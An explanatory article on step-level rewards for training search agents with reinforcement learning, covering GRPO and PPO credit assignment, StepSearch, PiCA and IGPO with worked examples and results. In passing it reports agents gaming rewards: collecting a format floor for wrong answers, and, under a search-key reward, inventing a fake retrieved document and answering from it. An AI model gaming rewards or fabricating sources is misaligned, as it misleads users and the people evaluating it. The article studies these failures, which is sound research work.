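# Step-by-step rewards for training search agents with reinforcement learning

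## Search agents and the problem with a single final reward

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by reasoning, writing search queries and reading the results until it has enough information to answer. Developers train these agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores the attempts, and each update makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The program usually scores only the final answer, so an attempt with five searches gets a single score that does not show which search found the decisive page.

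Credit assignment means working out which parts of an attempt helped or hurt its result. One way to do this is with step rewards, which score individual searches or pieces of reasoning. The standard training method does not use step rewards.

### The search loop

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question asking for the birth city and state of the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious. A model they had trained without a search engine answered from memory, took the singer to be Beyoncé, and wrongly gave Houston.

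The search agent first reasoned about what it needed to find, then searched for "Curious fragrance information". The search engine returned a Wikipedia passage naming Britney Spears. The agent then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and got a passage giving McComb, Mississippi. That was enough to answer the question, but the agent ran a third search, on the location of McComb, and read about Pike County before answering.

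Each round of reasoning, query and retrieved text is a step, and the complete attempt is a rollout. The language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and is prompted to put queries and answers between special tags. When it closes a query tag, generation pauses while a program sends the query to the search engine and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from the updated text. If it stops without a valid query or an answer, the program inserts an instruction to rethink. Jin and colleagues allowed four actions per question, and each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

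The Curious question has two hops. The agent cannot write the query about Spears until it has read the passage that names Spears. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) says the older method, which retrieves once with a query based only on the question, falls short on multi-hop questions because of this dependence. The dependence also makes training hard. According to *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026), a multi-hop rollout is useful only if it retrieves the bridge evidence (here, the Spears passage) and then the answer evidence, and when the training budget allows few rollouts, most of them retrieve neither.

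Seven question sets recur in this research, three of them single-hop. Natural Questions contains real queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. TriviaQA collects questions that trivia enthusiasts wrote. PopQA asks about entities that range from famous to obscure, which helps show where a model's memory starts to fail. The other four sets are multi-hop. For HotpotQA, crowd workers wrote questions that need two Wikipedia articles and marked the sentences that support the answer. 2WikiMultiHopQA combines Wikipedia text with a database of facts to generate questions of two to four hops. MuSiQue chains two to four single-hop questions together so that it is hard to skip one. Bamboogle has 125 two-hop questions, written by hand, that a popular search engine failed to answer directly. With so few questions, each one changes the score by 0.8 points.

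Two scores are widely used for short answers. Exact match is 1 if the answer is the same as the reference answer, ignoring case, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). For the Curious question, "McComb" alone scores 0 on exact match. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3.

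### From a score to an update

A language model with parameters $\theta$ defines a policy $\pi_\theta$: given a question $x$ and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, where $y$ is a rollout sampled from the policy. Nobody can differentiate through a search engine or a string comparison, so the gradient has to come from elsewhere. Policy-gradient methods use the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of an expectation into something a program can estimate from samples:

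$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

We sample a rollout, compute its reward, and raise the log-probability of each of its tokens in proportion to that reward. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward keeps the estimate correct on average as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled tokens, because the expected value of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero. A baseline close to the reward we would have predicted removes much of the noise. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. If the model always gets a question right, another right answer has an advantage near zero, which is sensible because there is little to learn from it.

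Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a brake. Rollouts are expensive, so one wants several updates from each batch, but after the first update the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \cdot)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \cdot)$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time, and maximises

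$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t \,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and $I_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved text. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops receiving any push once it has become 20% more probable. A token with negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If a token has moved the wrong way, say a ratio of 1.3 with an advantage of −1, the minimum selects −1.3 over −1.2, and the corrective push stays in force.

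PPO's baseline comes from a second network, the value model $V$, which learns to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. Generalized advantage estimation then combines its predictions with the rewards received:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $r_t$ is the reward on that token, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. $\lambda$ controls whether the estimate relies more on the value model (0) or the observed outcome (1). Jin and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. The sum then telescopes, and with a single final reward $R$ the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$.

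The choice of $\lambda$ affects credit assignment. For example, if each step counts as one action, the value model might predict 0.3 before the first search and 0.7 once the Spears passage is in the text. If the agent then makes a mistake and answers wrongly, the first search gets an advantage of $0 - 0.3 = -0.3$ with $\lambda = 1$, but $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$ with $\lambda = 0$. So PPO can in principle give a good search in a failed rollout a positive advantage without any step reward, but this is only as reliable as the value model's predictions, and the usual setting of $\lambda = 1$ rules it out.

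Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematics, drops the value model. That roughly halves the memory and compute of training, by the estimate of Jayadas and colleagues. In its place GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts of the same question and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

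Both methods use clipping and also penalise drift from a frozen copy of the starting model. They measure this drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ.

### Search-R1, the standard design

Search-R1 dates from March 2025, and most later work starts from it. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) credits it with establishing the now-standard way to train search agents. Search-R1 rewards only an exact match on the final answer. Jin and colleagues did not reward correct formatting because their model already followed the format well. They also did not train a reward model, because doing so would take more computation and because language models in large-scale reinforcement learning are sensitive to the form of a reward.

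The one refinement is the mask $I_t$ in the formula above, which excludes retrieved text from the loss. A rollout mixes tokens that the model wrote with tokens that the search engine supplied. The model's parameters do not determine what a search engine returns for a given query, so the retrieved tokens should not contribute to the policy gradient. If they stay in the loss, a successful rollout trains the model to recite the Wikipedia passages it retrieved. With PPO, masking raised average exact match over the seven benchmarks from 0.343 to 0.431 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, and from 0.262 to 0.303 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

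Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed after long training, while PPO stayed stable. Despite this, GRPO has since become the more common choice for search agents, and the weakness of a single final reward is clearest in GRPO.

### One group, worked by hand

Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts for the Curious question. The first runs as described above and earns a reward of 1. The second also finds the Spears passage with its first search, then reads that Spears grew up in Kentwood, Louisiana, and gives that as its answer. The third guesses Houston. The fourth spends its searches on perfume reviews and gives up. The last three rollouts each earn 0.

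The mean is 0.25, so the deviations are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and their squares add up to 0.75. Dividing by $G - 1 = 3$ gives a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) uses this sample standard deviation. Dividing by 4 instead gives the one success an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1} = 1.73$, the figure in *sGPO* (2026), and each failure −0.58. For a fixed group size, the choice of divisor only rescales the update.

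*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) explains that Search-R1 gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. The second rollout's first search found exactly the right page but gets −0.5, the same as the Houston guess. The third search in the first rollout gets +1.5 even though it added nothing to the answer.

Policy gradients average over many rollouts, which should reduce this problem because a good first search should appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. If the first two rollouts open with the same query, its tokens receive +1.5 once and −0.5 once (ignoring the adjustment for rollout length), so the net update makes the query more likely. Over enough rollouts, training favors the good search, so the final reward is a noisy signal for searching but not a systematically wrong one. However, training may need many rollouts when each includes several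 searches, and when the successful rollout words its query differently, so that the good query in the failed one receives only the −0.5.

*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common this misplaced blame is. It counted a penalised step as probably correct if all the documents the step retrieved also appeared in correct rollouts of the same question. On Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of penalised intermediate steps met this criterion, and the problem was worse in early rounds, which leave more time for something else to go wrong. However, in the Curious group, the criterion would count a search that returned only the page on McComb's location as probably correct, because the successful rollout also retrieved that page, though it didn't help. It would also miss a step that retrieved a useful page no successful rollout found. The 44% figure therefore suggests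 that the problem is common, but the exact share is uncertain.

### Groups in which everyone fails

If all four rollouts fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0 (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). Even if one of them contains an excellent first search, the update doesn't reinforce it. The advantages are also 0 when all four answers are correct. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) points out that the group has already used its searches and page fetches by the time its rewards turn out to be identical.

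If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts is tied is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Duncun and colleagues calculate this for groups of eight, and the column for groups of four uses the same formula.

| Success rate on the question | Ties, groups of 4 | Ties, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.20 | 41% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% |

Hard questions are therefore mostly wasted. Real groups probably tie more often than in the table, because rollouts of the same question are not independent. If they all issue the same query and get the same page, which lacks the answer, they all fail.

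Measurements from search training are scarce. Coelho and colleagues tracked groups of four during training. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, all-correct groups rose to about 35% of those sampled, but all-wrong groups were the most common kind throughout. For a 4-billion-parameter model, all-correct groups reached nearly 50%. Their method returns tied questions to the pool and samples them again, which inflates these shares relative to plain GRPO. They also found that ties are often temporary, with roughly a fifth of all questions in the pool going from a tied group to a mixed one later in training. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that ties affect a substantial portion of GRPO training on search, more so for smaller models. The most precise figure comes from mathematics. In a GRPO run with groups of eight on MATH, a set of competition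 problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted ties in 58.77% of training steps overall, rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

The start of training must be even worse for very small search agents. Jayadas and colleagues trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with groups of five rollouts, and early in training only 4.5 to 4.8% of rollouts matched the reference answer. If every question were equally hard, then by the formula 78 to 79% of groups would tie under an exact-match reward. Some questions are much harder than others, so the expected share is higher.

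A simple remedy is to keep the single final reward but give partial credit, so that wrong answers no longer all score the same. Jayadas and colleagues compared three final-answer rewards on that model, with three training runs each: exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for wrong answers in valid format. At equal training length, the average exact-match scores on the benchmarks were 0.271, 0.305 and 0.307 respectively. The exact-match reward came last in all three sets of runs, even on the score it directly optimises. They suspect that tied rewards are the cause, which is plausible, but they did not record how much rewards varied within groups. In the one set of runs that lasted a full pass through the data, the exact-match run recovered and scored slightly higher than F1 with the floor, so it may only have been slower to learn.

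Partial credit breaks ties between rollouts but doesn't improve credit assignment, because F1 compares words in the answer and doesn't measure the research behind it. "Kentwood, Louisiana" scores 0 even though it came from the rollout that had correctly identified the singer, while a wild guess of "Jackson, Mississippi" scores 0.5.

### What a step reward can score

Researchers had met the same problem in mathematics. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps for school word problems, and in 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on human labels for the steps of harder solutions. A line of algebra can be checked for validity, but a search query is neither true nor false, so rewarding a search agent's steps first requires defining a "correct step", and there are at least four things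 one might score.

One is whether the agent's statements are true, which is only partly informative. The model that answered Houston made two claims: that the singer is Beyoncé, which is false, and that Beyoncé was born in Houston, which is true. A scorer that checks each claim separately gives this chain half marks, even though the first error makes the second claim irrelevant. A statement can also be supported by the retrieved text but false, because the agent may accurately report a passage that is wrong or out of date.

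Retrieved text is useful if it brings the agent closer to the answer. The passage on Curious was useful because it names Spears. It also reports that the perfume was the best-selling fragrance in department stores in 2004 and that Spears reportedly earned $52 million from the endorsement. Those facts are on topic and, we can assume, true, but they don't help answer a question about a birthplace. The page about Kentwood in the invented second rollout is a harder case because it is accurate and about the right person, yet it led to the wrong answer.

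A search can also return good evidence that the agent did not need. In the Curious example, the agent had already found "McComb, Mississippi" before its third search. That search returned a passage placing McComb in Pike County and giving its 2010 population as 12,790. Jin and colleagues interpret this search as the model verifying its conclusion, and someone who values checking might not want to penalize it. Whether a search is needed also depends on the model. A model that confuses Spears with Beyoncé needs the first search, while one that remembers who launched Curious could skip it.

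A reward can also check form, such as whether the query sits between the right tags and the output follows the required structure. Form is easy to check but doesn't measure the quality of the content. In one set of runs by Jayadas and colleagues, the reward that included the 0.1 floor for valid format reached the highest training score of the three, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%. The agent was receiving the floor for wrong answers in the correct format.

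*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) sorts rewards by when they arrive, rather than by what they score, into outcome rewards and process rewards. Both groups include the kinds described above. R-Search scores usefulness by checking how well a separate model can answer from the evidence the agent gathered. IKEA scores necessity by giving a higher reward for a correct answer that took fewer searches. The survey classifies both as outcome rewards because each judges the rollout as a whole. StepSearch, which it classifies as a process reward, scores each retrieval for the information it adds and subtracts a penalty for redundancy, so the reward at each step reflects both usefulness and necessity.

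## Rewarding searches that retrieve known evidence

Datasets such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue mark the passages that support each answer, which researchers call gold passages. During training, a program can compare the passages a search returned with the gold passages and reward the agent for matches.

The simplest version scores the rollout as a whole. In *$S^3$-R1* (2026), the reward is the average of exact match and recall, the share of gold passages that the agent retrieved at any point. Suppose the Curious question had two gold passages, one naming Britney Spears and one giving her birthplace. The rollout that found the first passage and answered Kentwood would have a recall of 0.5 and a reward of 0.25, while the Houston guess would still get 0. But an agent that answers correctly from memory, without retrieving anything, gets 0.5, and so does an agent that retrieves every gold passage and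 answers wrongly. All the searches in a rollout still share one score.

### How StepSearch scores a search

In *StepSearch* (May 2025), Wang, Zheng and colleagues scored each search separately. To create reference queries, they started from the single-hop questions that make up each MuSiQue question. They had GPT-4o turn these into a coherent series of sub-questions with answers, then write several search queries for each sub-question. They sent every query to several sources, such as Google, Bing and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and kept it only if at least half returned valid results. This gave them about 60,000 reference queries. They trained the agent on 19,000 questions.

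To compute the step reward, StepSearch compares retrieved documents with the gold passages using TF-IDF, which turns a text into a list of word weights. A word weighs more if it occurs often in the text and less if it occurs in many other texts, so "fragrance" gets a far higher weight than "the". The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words.

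For each gold passage $g_i$, the program finds the most similar document among those that search $t$ returned, and calls that similarity $c_i^t$. It also keeps a record $m_i$ of the best similarity that any search so far has reached, starting from 0. The information gain of a search is the average improvement over this record across the $n$ gold passages:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(c_i^t - m_i^{t-1},\, 0\big), \qquad m_i^t = \max\big(m_i^{t-1},\, c_i^t\big)$$

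Finding the same gold passage again therefore adds no gain. StepSearch also subtracts a redundancy penalty $P_t$, the share of retrieved documents that an earlier search had already returned. Wang and colleagues added it because they saw agents repeat searches to confirm what they had already found, which wasted the search budget and, in their view, made hallucinations worse. The step reward is $r_t = G_t - P_t$, which StepSearch assigns to the last token of the step.

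Here is an example with two gold passages, A and B, and three documents per search.

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Best similarity to A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best similarity to B | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Information gain | (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45 | (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25 |
| Documents seen before | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Step reward | 0.45 | 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08 |

The second search got a negative reward because one of its three documents was a repeat, even though it brought the agent much closer to passage B, which the first search had missed.

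This follows from how the reward is defined. The gains in a rollout add up to the average of the final records, so they can't exceed 1 in total, however many searches the agent runs. The penalties have no such limit, and a single search that returns only old documents loses a full point. On a question with four gold passages, a search that raises the similarity for one of them from 0 to 1 gains 0.25. If one of the three documents it returns is a repeat, the penalty of 1/3 makes its reward negative. With three gold passages, the same search would have a reward of zero. So the penalty is harshest on the questions with the most hops, where repeats are also hard to avoid. The second query usually contains a name from the first result, as "Britney Spears birthplace" does, and the agent doesn't control the search engine's ranking, which may well include the first passage again.

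A negative step reward does not always make the search less likely, because a correct final answer can outweigh the −0.08 in PPO's advantage. The formula also penalizes checking less than its motivation suggests. In the Curious example, the agent's third search, on the location of McComb, would get a reward of about 0 if it returned only new documents, because it would neither add gold evidence nor repeat earlier results.

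### Results at two model sizes

Wang and colleagues compared StepSearch with PPO and GRPO, which both used only the F1 of the final answer as a reward. They also removed or isolated parts of the StepSearch reward. The table gives the average of their exact match scores on four benchmarks (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle) for the Qwen2.5 base models.

| Reward in training | 3B | 7B |
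|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, GRPO | 0.213 | 0.305 |
| Final answer only, PPO | 0.179 | 0.322 |
| PPO with search-key reward | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| PPO with redundancy penalty | 0.190 | – |
| PPO with information gain | 0.298 | – |
| PPO with gain and penalty | 0.300 | 0.357 |
| PPO with search-key reward and penalty | – | 0.340 |
| PPO with search-key reward and gain | – | 0.315 |
| All three (StepSearch) | 0.294 | 0.362 |

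At 3B the improvement is large, 8 points over GRPO and nearly 12 over PPO, and it appears on all four benchmarks. At 7B the improvement over PPO is 4 points, mostly from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where exact match rose from 0.282 to 0.385. Exact match rose by 0.6 points on HotpotQA, 1.8 on MuSiQue, and 3.5 on Bamboogle, or about four Bamboogle questions.

The part of the reward that matters differs between the two model sizes. At 3B, information gain accounts for the whole improvement, and the full reward does no better than the gain alone. At 7B, adding the gain to the search-key reward slightly lowered the average, from 0.324 to 0.315, and the average improved only when the penalty was also added. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't help by itself but reduces repetition in the agent's searches when combined with the gain. The 7B results fit that reading, but at 3B adding the penalty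 to the gain raised the score by only 0.002. The tables give one score per setting with no spread across repeated runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

Comparisons with other published agents are harder to interpret because the training data differ. Search-R1 was trained on 170,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, while StepSearch was trained on 19,000 from MuSiQue and used a much smaller document collection. The 7B base version of Search-R1 scores higher on HotpotQA, 0.432 to 0.380, and StepSearch scores higher on the other three benchmarks, including MuSiQue. StepSearch did this well with a ninth of the data, but MuSiQue may be better training material for multi-hop search. Wang and colleagues write that they don't know how StepSearch would do with as much data as Search-R1.

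ReSearch, an agent trained with answer and format rewards, is a closer match to StepSearch because both were trained on 19,000 MuSiQue questions. StepSearch beats it by an average of 9 points with the 7B base model but only 1.4 with the 7B instruction-tuned model. On Bamboogle, the instruction-tuned ReSearch scores higher.

The reward also doesn't seem to make up for a small number of rollouts. *Can David Beat Goliath?* reran StepSearch with 144 rollouts per update on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. StepSearch averaged 7.8% exact match on six multi-hop benchmarks, against 10.7% for Tree-GRPO, which branches its rollouts and uses only final-answer rewards. At 7B the averages were 28.2% and 33.5%. Each method kept its own released training configuration, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but it suggests that rewarding the retrieval of gold passages helps little when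 the agent hardly ever retrieves one.

### Rewarding the wording of a query

StepSearch's third component, the search-key reward, doesn't depend on the retrieved documents. It compares the agent's queries with the reference queries from GPT-4o. For each sub-question, the program takes the highest word-level F1 between any query the agent wrote and any reference query for that sub-question. It averages these values over the $M$ sub-questions:

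$$r_{\text{key}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \max_{j,\,t}\ \text{F1}(q_t, k_{ij})$$

Here $q_t$ is the agent's query at step $t$ and $k_{ij}$ is the $j$-th reference query for sub-question $i$. The program multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the final-answer reward, so this isn't strictly a step reward.

Word overlap is a crude test of a query. If the reference is "Britney Spears birthplace" and the agent writes "where was Britney Spears born", the queries share two words, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (5 + 3) = 0.5, even though they mean the same thing. Using several reference queries per sub-question reduces this problem.

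Wang and colleagues found that the search-key reward made training converge much faster. Without the step reward, however, it could also lead to earlier hallucination and reward collapse, with the model producing incoherent responses and failing to converge. In one rollout from such training, the agent closed its search tag incorrectly, so no search ran. It then invented a document about Otto von Bismarck in place of the search results and based its answer on that.

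A likely reason is that the search-key reward depends on what the agent writes, not on what the search engine returns, while information gain is 0 unless real documents come back. The search-key reward also seems to have helped little. In the table, removing it from the full method at 7B lowered average exact match by 0.5 points and slightly raised average F1.

### PiCA and credit that depends on earlier steps

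*PiCA* (Liu, Niu et al., 2026) argues that methods such as StepSearch score each step in isolation, although each step in a multi-hop search depends on the ones before. This objection only partly applies to StepSearch, because its record of best matches makes the reward for a passage depend on what earlier searches found. But the StepSearch formula uses only the documents, so if the agent retrieves the passage naming Spears and then writes that the singer is Beyoncé, the search gets the same gain as if the agent had read the passage correctly.

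PiCA, from May 2026, replaces the similarity formula with a reward model, a second language model that reads the question and the rollout so far. It estimates $f(t)$, the probability that the final answer will be correct given everything up to step $t$. The step reward is the change in the logarithm of this probability:

$$r_t = \log f(t) - \log f(t-1)$$

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.2, rises to 0.5 after the first search, falls to 0.4 after a confusing second search and reaches 0.8 after the third. The rewards are 0.92, −0.22 and 0.69, which add up to 1.39, the logarithm of 0.8/0.2. Because of the logarithm, the same increase gives a larger reward when the estimate is lower. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 gives 0.41, while going from 0.7 to 0.8 gives 0.13.

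This form is called potential-based shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that, under certain conditions, adding the change in a state's score to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The intermediate scores cancel, so an agent can't collect extra reward by losing ground and regaining it. In PiCA, the sum of these changes depends only on the first and last estimates. If the last estimate were always exactly right, it would repeat the verdict on the answer. The guarantee doesn't fully carry over to PiCA, because a learned estimate can be wrong and PiCA also subtracts a growing penalty from later steps to discourage long searches.

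To train the reward model, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 attempt about 12,000 questions from the StepSearch data five times each, for about 60,000 rollouts. A judge model then compared every step with the reference sub-questions and sub-answers, and labelled those that made the expected progress as pivot steps. Training combines two losses. The first pushes the last estimate towards 1 for rollouts with a correct answer and towards 0 for the rest. The second pushes the estimate up at every pivot step, even in rollouts that fail later, so a good search followed by a bad answer can still earn a positive reward. Because of this second loss, $f$ is not purely a probability of success.

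Five people checked the labels on 100 rollouts, and Liu and colleagues estimate from their judgments that about 5% of the labels in the training set are wrong. The reward model had an accuracy of 91.6% and a precision of 83.6% against the annotators' majority vote, so about one in six steps that it treated as pivotal were not pivotal according to the annotators. Accuracy fell only to 90.5% on rollouts from an agent that had trained for 100 updates. This is reassuring because a reward model often becomes less reliable as the agent's behaviour moves away from the data the model learned from.

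Liu and colleagues then trained agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with no step labels for those questions. Exact match averaged 39.6% at 3B and 42.6% at 7B across the seven benchmarks. They report relative gains of 15.1% and 12.1% over PPO with only a final-answer reward, which implies baseline scores of about 34.4% and 38.0%. They also report gains of 6.6% for Qwen3-4B and 34.0% for Llama 3.1-8B. The lead over the best competing method at 7B is much smaller, 42.6% to 41.7%.

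Another experiment allowed ten searches per question instead of four. With a 7B model, PPO with the final-answer reward then averaged 42.9%, and PiCA still did better at 45.5%. Allowing more searches improved PPO as much as PiCA had with four searches.

The ablation compares the F1 reward alone, F1 with the penalty for long searches, and F1 with both the penalty and PiCA. With F1 and the penalty but no PiCA, responses kept getting shorter and performance collapsed after about 100 updates. Adding PiCA kept performance stable. No version used a reward model trained only on final answers, so we can't tell how much the pivot labels contributed or whether step labels are worth having.

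Liu and colleagues also tested several agents with a real web search engine on three harder benchmarks, GAIA, WebWalker and Humanity's Last Exam. StepSearch scored below Search-R1 on all three, averaging 9.1 against 12.9. PiCA averaged 13.6, and Information Gain-based Policy Optimization, which uses no passage labels, averaged 13.5. The questions are very different from the training data, and StepSearch had the smallest and narrowest training set, so its lower scores may have little to do with its reward. Still, these results give no sign that learning to find gold passages in Wikipedia makes an agent better at searching the web.

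### What the labels cost

StepSearch needs gold passages for every question it trains on. PiCA needs them only for the reward model, but Liu and colleagues still list its dependence on labour-intensive annotation as a limitation. Most of the human work for both methods was done years earlier, when MuSiQue was created, but anyone who wants to train on medical literature or a company's internal documents would have to pay for new annotation.

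*HaPRL* (2026) is one of the few papers to report how much work this annotation takes, although it studies agents that search within images. Recording the order in which people inspected the relevant regions took 27.6 person-hours. The paper compares a reward based on these human traces with substitutes that require less human work, under identical training. Compared with the final-answer reward, a fixed bonus for each new crop of the image added 1.74 points, and a reward for covering the region with the final evidence added 4.63. The human traces added 4.41 points over the best substitute. If text search behaves similarly, marking where the evidence is would bring about half of the gain, and a few days spent recording the order in which people search could bring the rest.

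Another option is to start with the evidence and write questions from it, so that nobody has to label the evidence afterwards. *Can David Beat Goliath?* follows hyperlinks between Wikipedia pages to get a chain of documents, then has a 3-billion-parameter model work backwards along the chain to write a question. It keeps the question only if the chain is necessary and sufficient to answer it. The chain serves as the gold evidence, and the reward gives equal weight to the answer and to the share of the chain that the agent retrieved.

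Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, link facts from the database Wikidata to the Wikipedia sentences that state them, and combine the facts into 14,000 training questions. They also record which facts depend on which, so they can reward evidence coverage while either accounting for these dependencies or ignoring them. The drawback is that the questions are artificial, and all begin with "What is the name of".

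### Valid sources that nobody marked

Automatically constructed labels take little work to produce, but they can be incomplete. Suppose the gold passage for Spears's birthplace is from the article about Spears, and the agent instead finds the article about McComb, which lists Spears among the people born there. The agent has the information it needs, but the labels don't include this page.

How the reward treats the McComb article depends on the matching rule. Huang and colleagues give credit only if a retrieved chunk comes from the annotated page and paragraph and contains the start of the marked answer, so the McComb article would get no credit. *GRASP* (2026) uses both the recall and the precision of the pages an agent reads, judged by the gold titles in HotpotQA. Under this rule, the McComb article would lower the score, since every page without a gold title reduces precision. This is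 less of a problem in the version of HotpotQA that GRASP uses, where each question comes with a small set of paragraphs and the unmarked ones are mostly distractors. It is more of a problem on the open web, where thousands of pages may give the same birthplace.

StepSearch's similarity measure is less strict, so the McComb article would earn partial credit for sharing some words with the gold passage. But the measure also rewards passages that share words with the gold passage and lack the fact. For example, a page about another Spears perfume could score closer to the gold passage about Curious than a news item that names the singer in one line. *Can David Beat Goliath?* criticises StepSearch for this, calling lexical similarity a noisy proxy for retrieving the evidence.

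Missing labels can also teach the agent to keep searching after it has found the answer. As the StepSearch formula is written, the gains over a rollout can add up to 1, as much as the reward for a perfect answer. An agent that has already found the birthplace on an unmarked page could therefore raise its reward by searching for the gold passage it no longer needs.

PiCA has a similar problem. Its judge is instructed to mark a step as bad if the query departs significantly from the reference sub-questions, so a clever shortcut to the right answer may be labelled a mistake. The loss on final answers works against this by also training the reward model on the success of such rollouts.

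Researchers know that their labels are incomplete. *STAMP* (2026), a method for long searches, describes its evidence graph as a training scaffold, not an exhaustive set of valid paths. To depend less on particular pages, *EG-GRPO* (2026) lists the facts that an answer requires and credits each one to the first step at which a retrieved source supports it. The McComb article would then count in full. However, someone still has to produce the list of facts, and deciding whether a text supports a fact is harder to automate than comparing page titles. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops passage labels and instead measures how much the retrieved documents raise the probability of the reference answer.

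## Rewarding searches that make the correct answer more likely

Every training question comes with a reference answer. If a search finds useful evidence, a language model should give that answer a higher probability after reading the results than before. A program can measure this change after each step and use it as the step reward, without a separately trained reward model or labels showing which passages support the answer.

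### How IGPO scores a step

Wang and colleagues published Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO) in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. IGPO uses the agent's own model as the scorer. After each step, the program takes the rollout so far, adds a fixed sentence stating that there is now enough information to answer, and places the reference answer between the answer tags. The model doesn't write anything at this point. The program only reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of the reference answer, and averages the logarithms:

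$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid q,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{<j})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_{\le t}$ is the rollout up to the end of step $t$, and $a_1,\dots,a_L$ are the tokens of the reference answer. The reward for step $t$ is the change in $\Phi$, $r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$. Dividing by $L$ stops long answers from producing larger rewards just because they have more tokens.

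Suppose the value is −3.0 before the first search, −1.8 after it and −1.9 after the second. The rewards for the two searches are +1.2 and −0.1. The probability of a typical token of the answer rises from 5% to 17%, then falls to 15%. The rewards add up to 1.1, the end value minus the start value, −1.9 − (−3.0), because the middle value cancels.

One question in the paper asks for the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. The agent's first search returned Augusta Marie's own dates and received a reward of −0.39, probably because the text now contained a wrong date. The second search, on her parents, returned her mother's name and received +0.45. The third returned her mother's date of birth and received +0.78.

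Another question asks which of two films has the younger director. The agent searched for release dates (step reward −0.80) and then for birth years (+0.42), but it reasoned that the director born earlier was the younger one. The search for birth years still earned a positive reward, even though the final answer scored 0.

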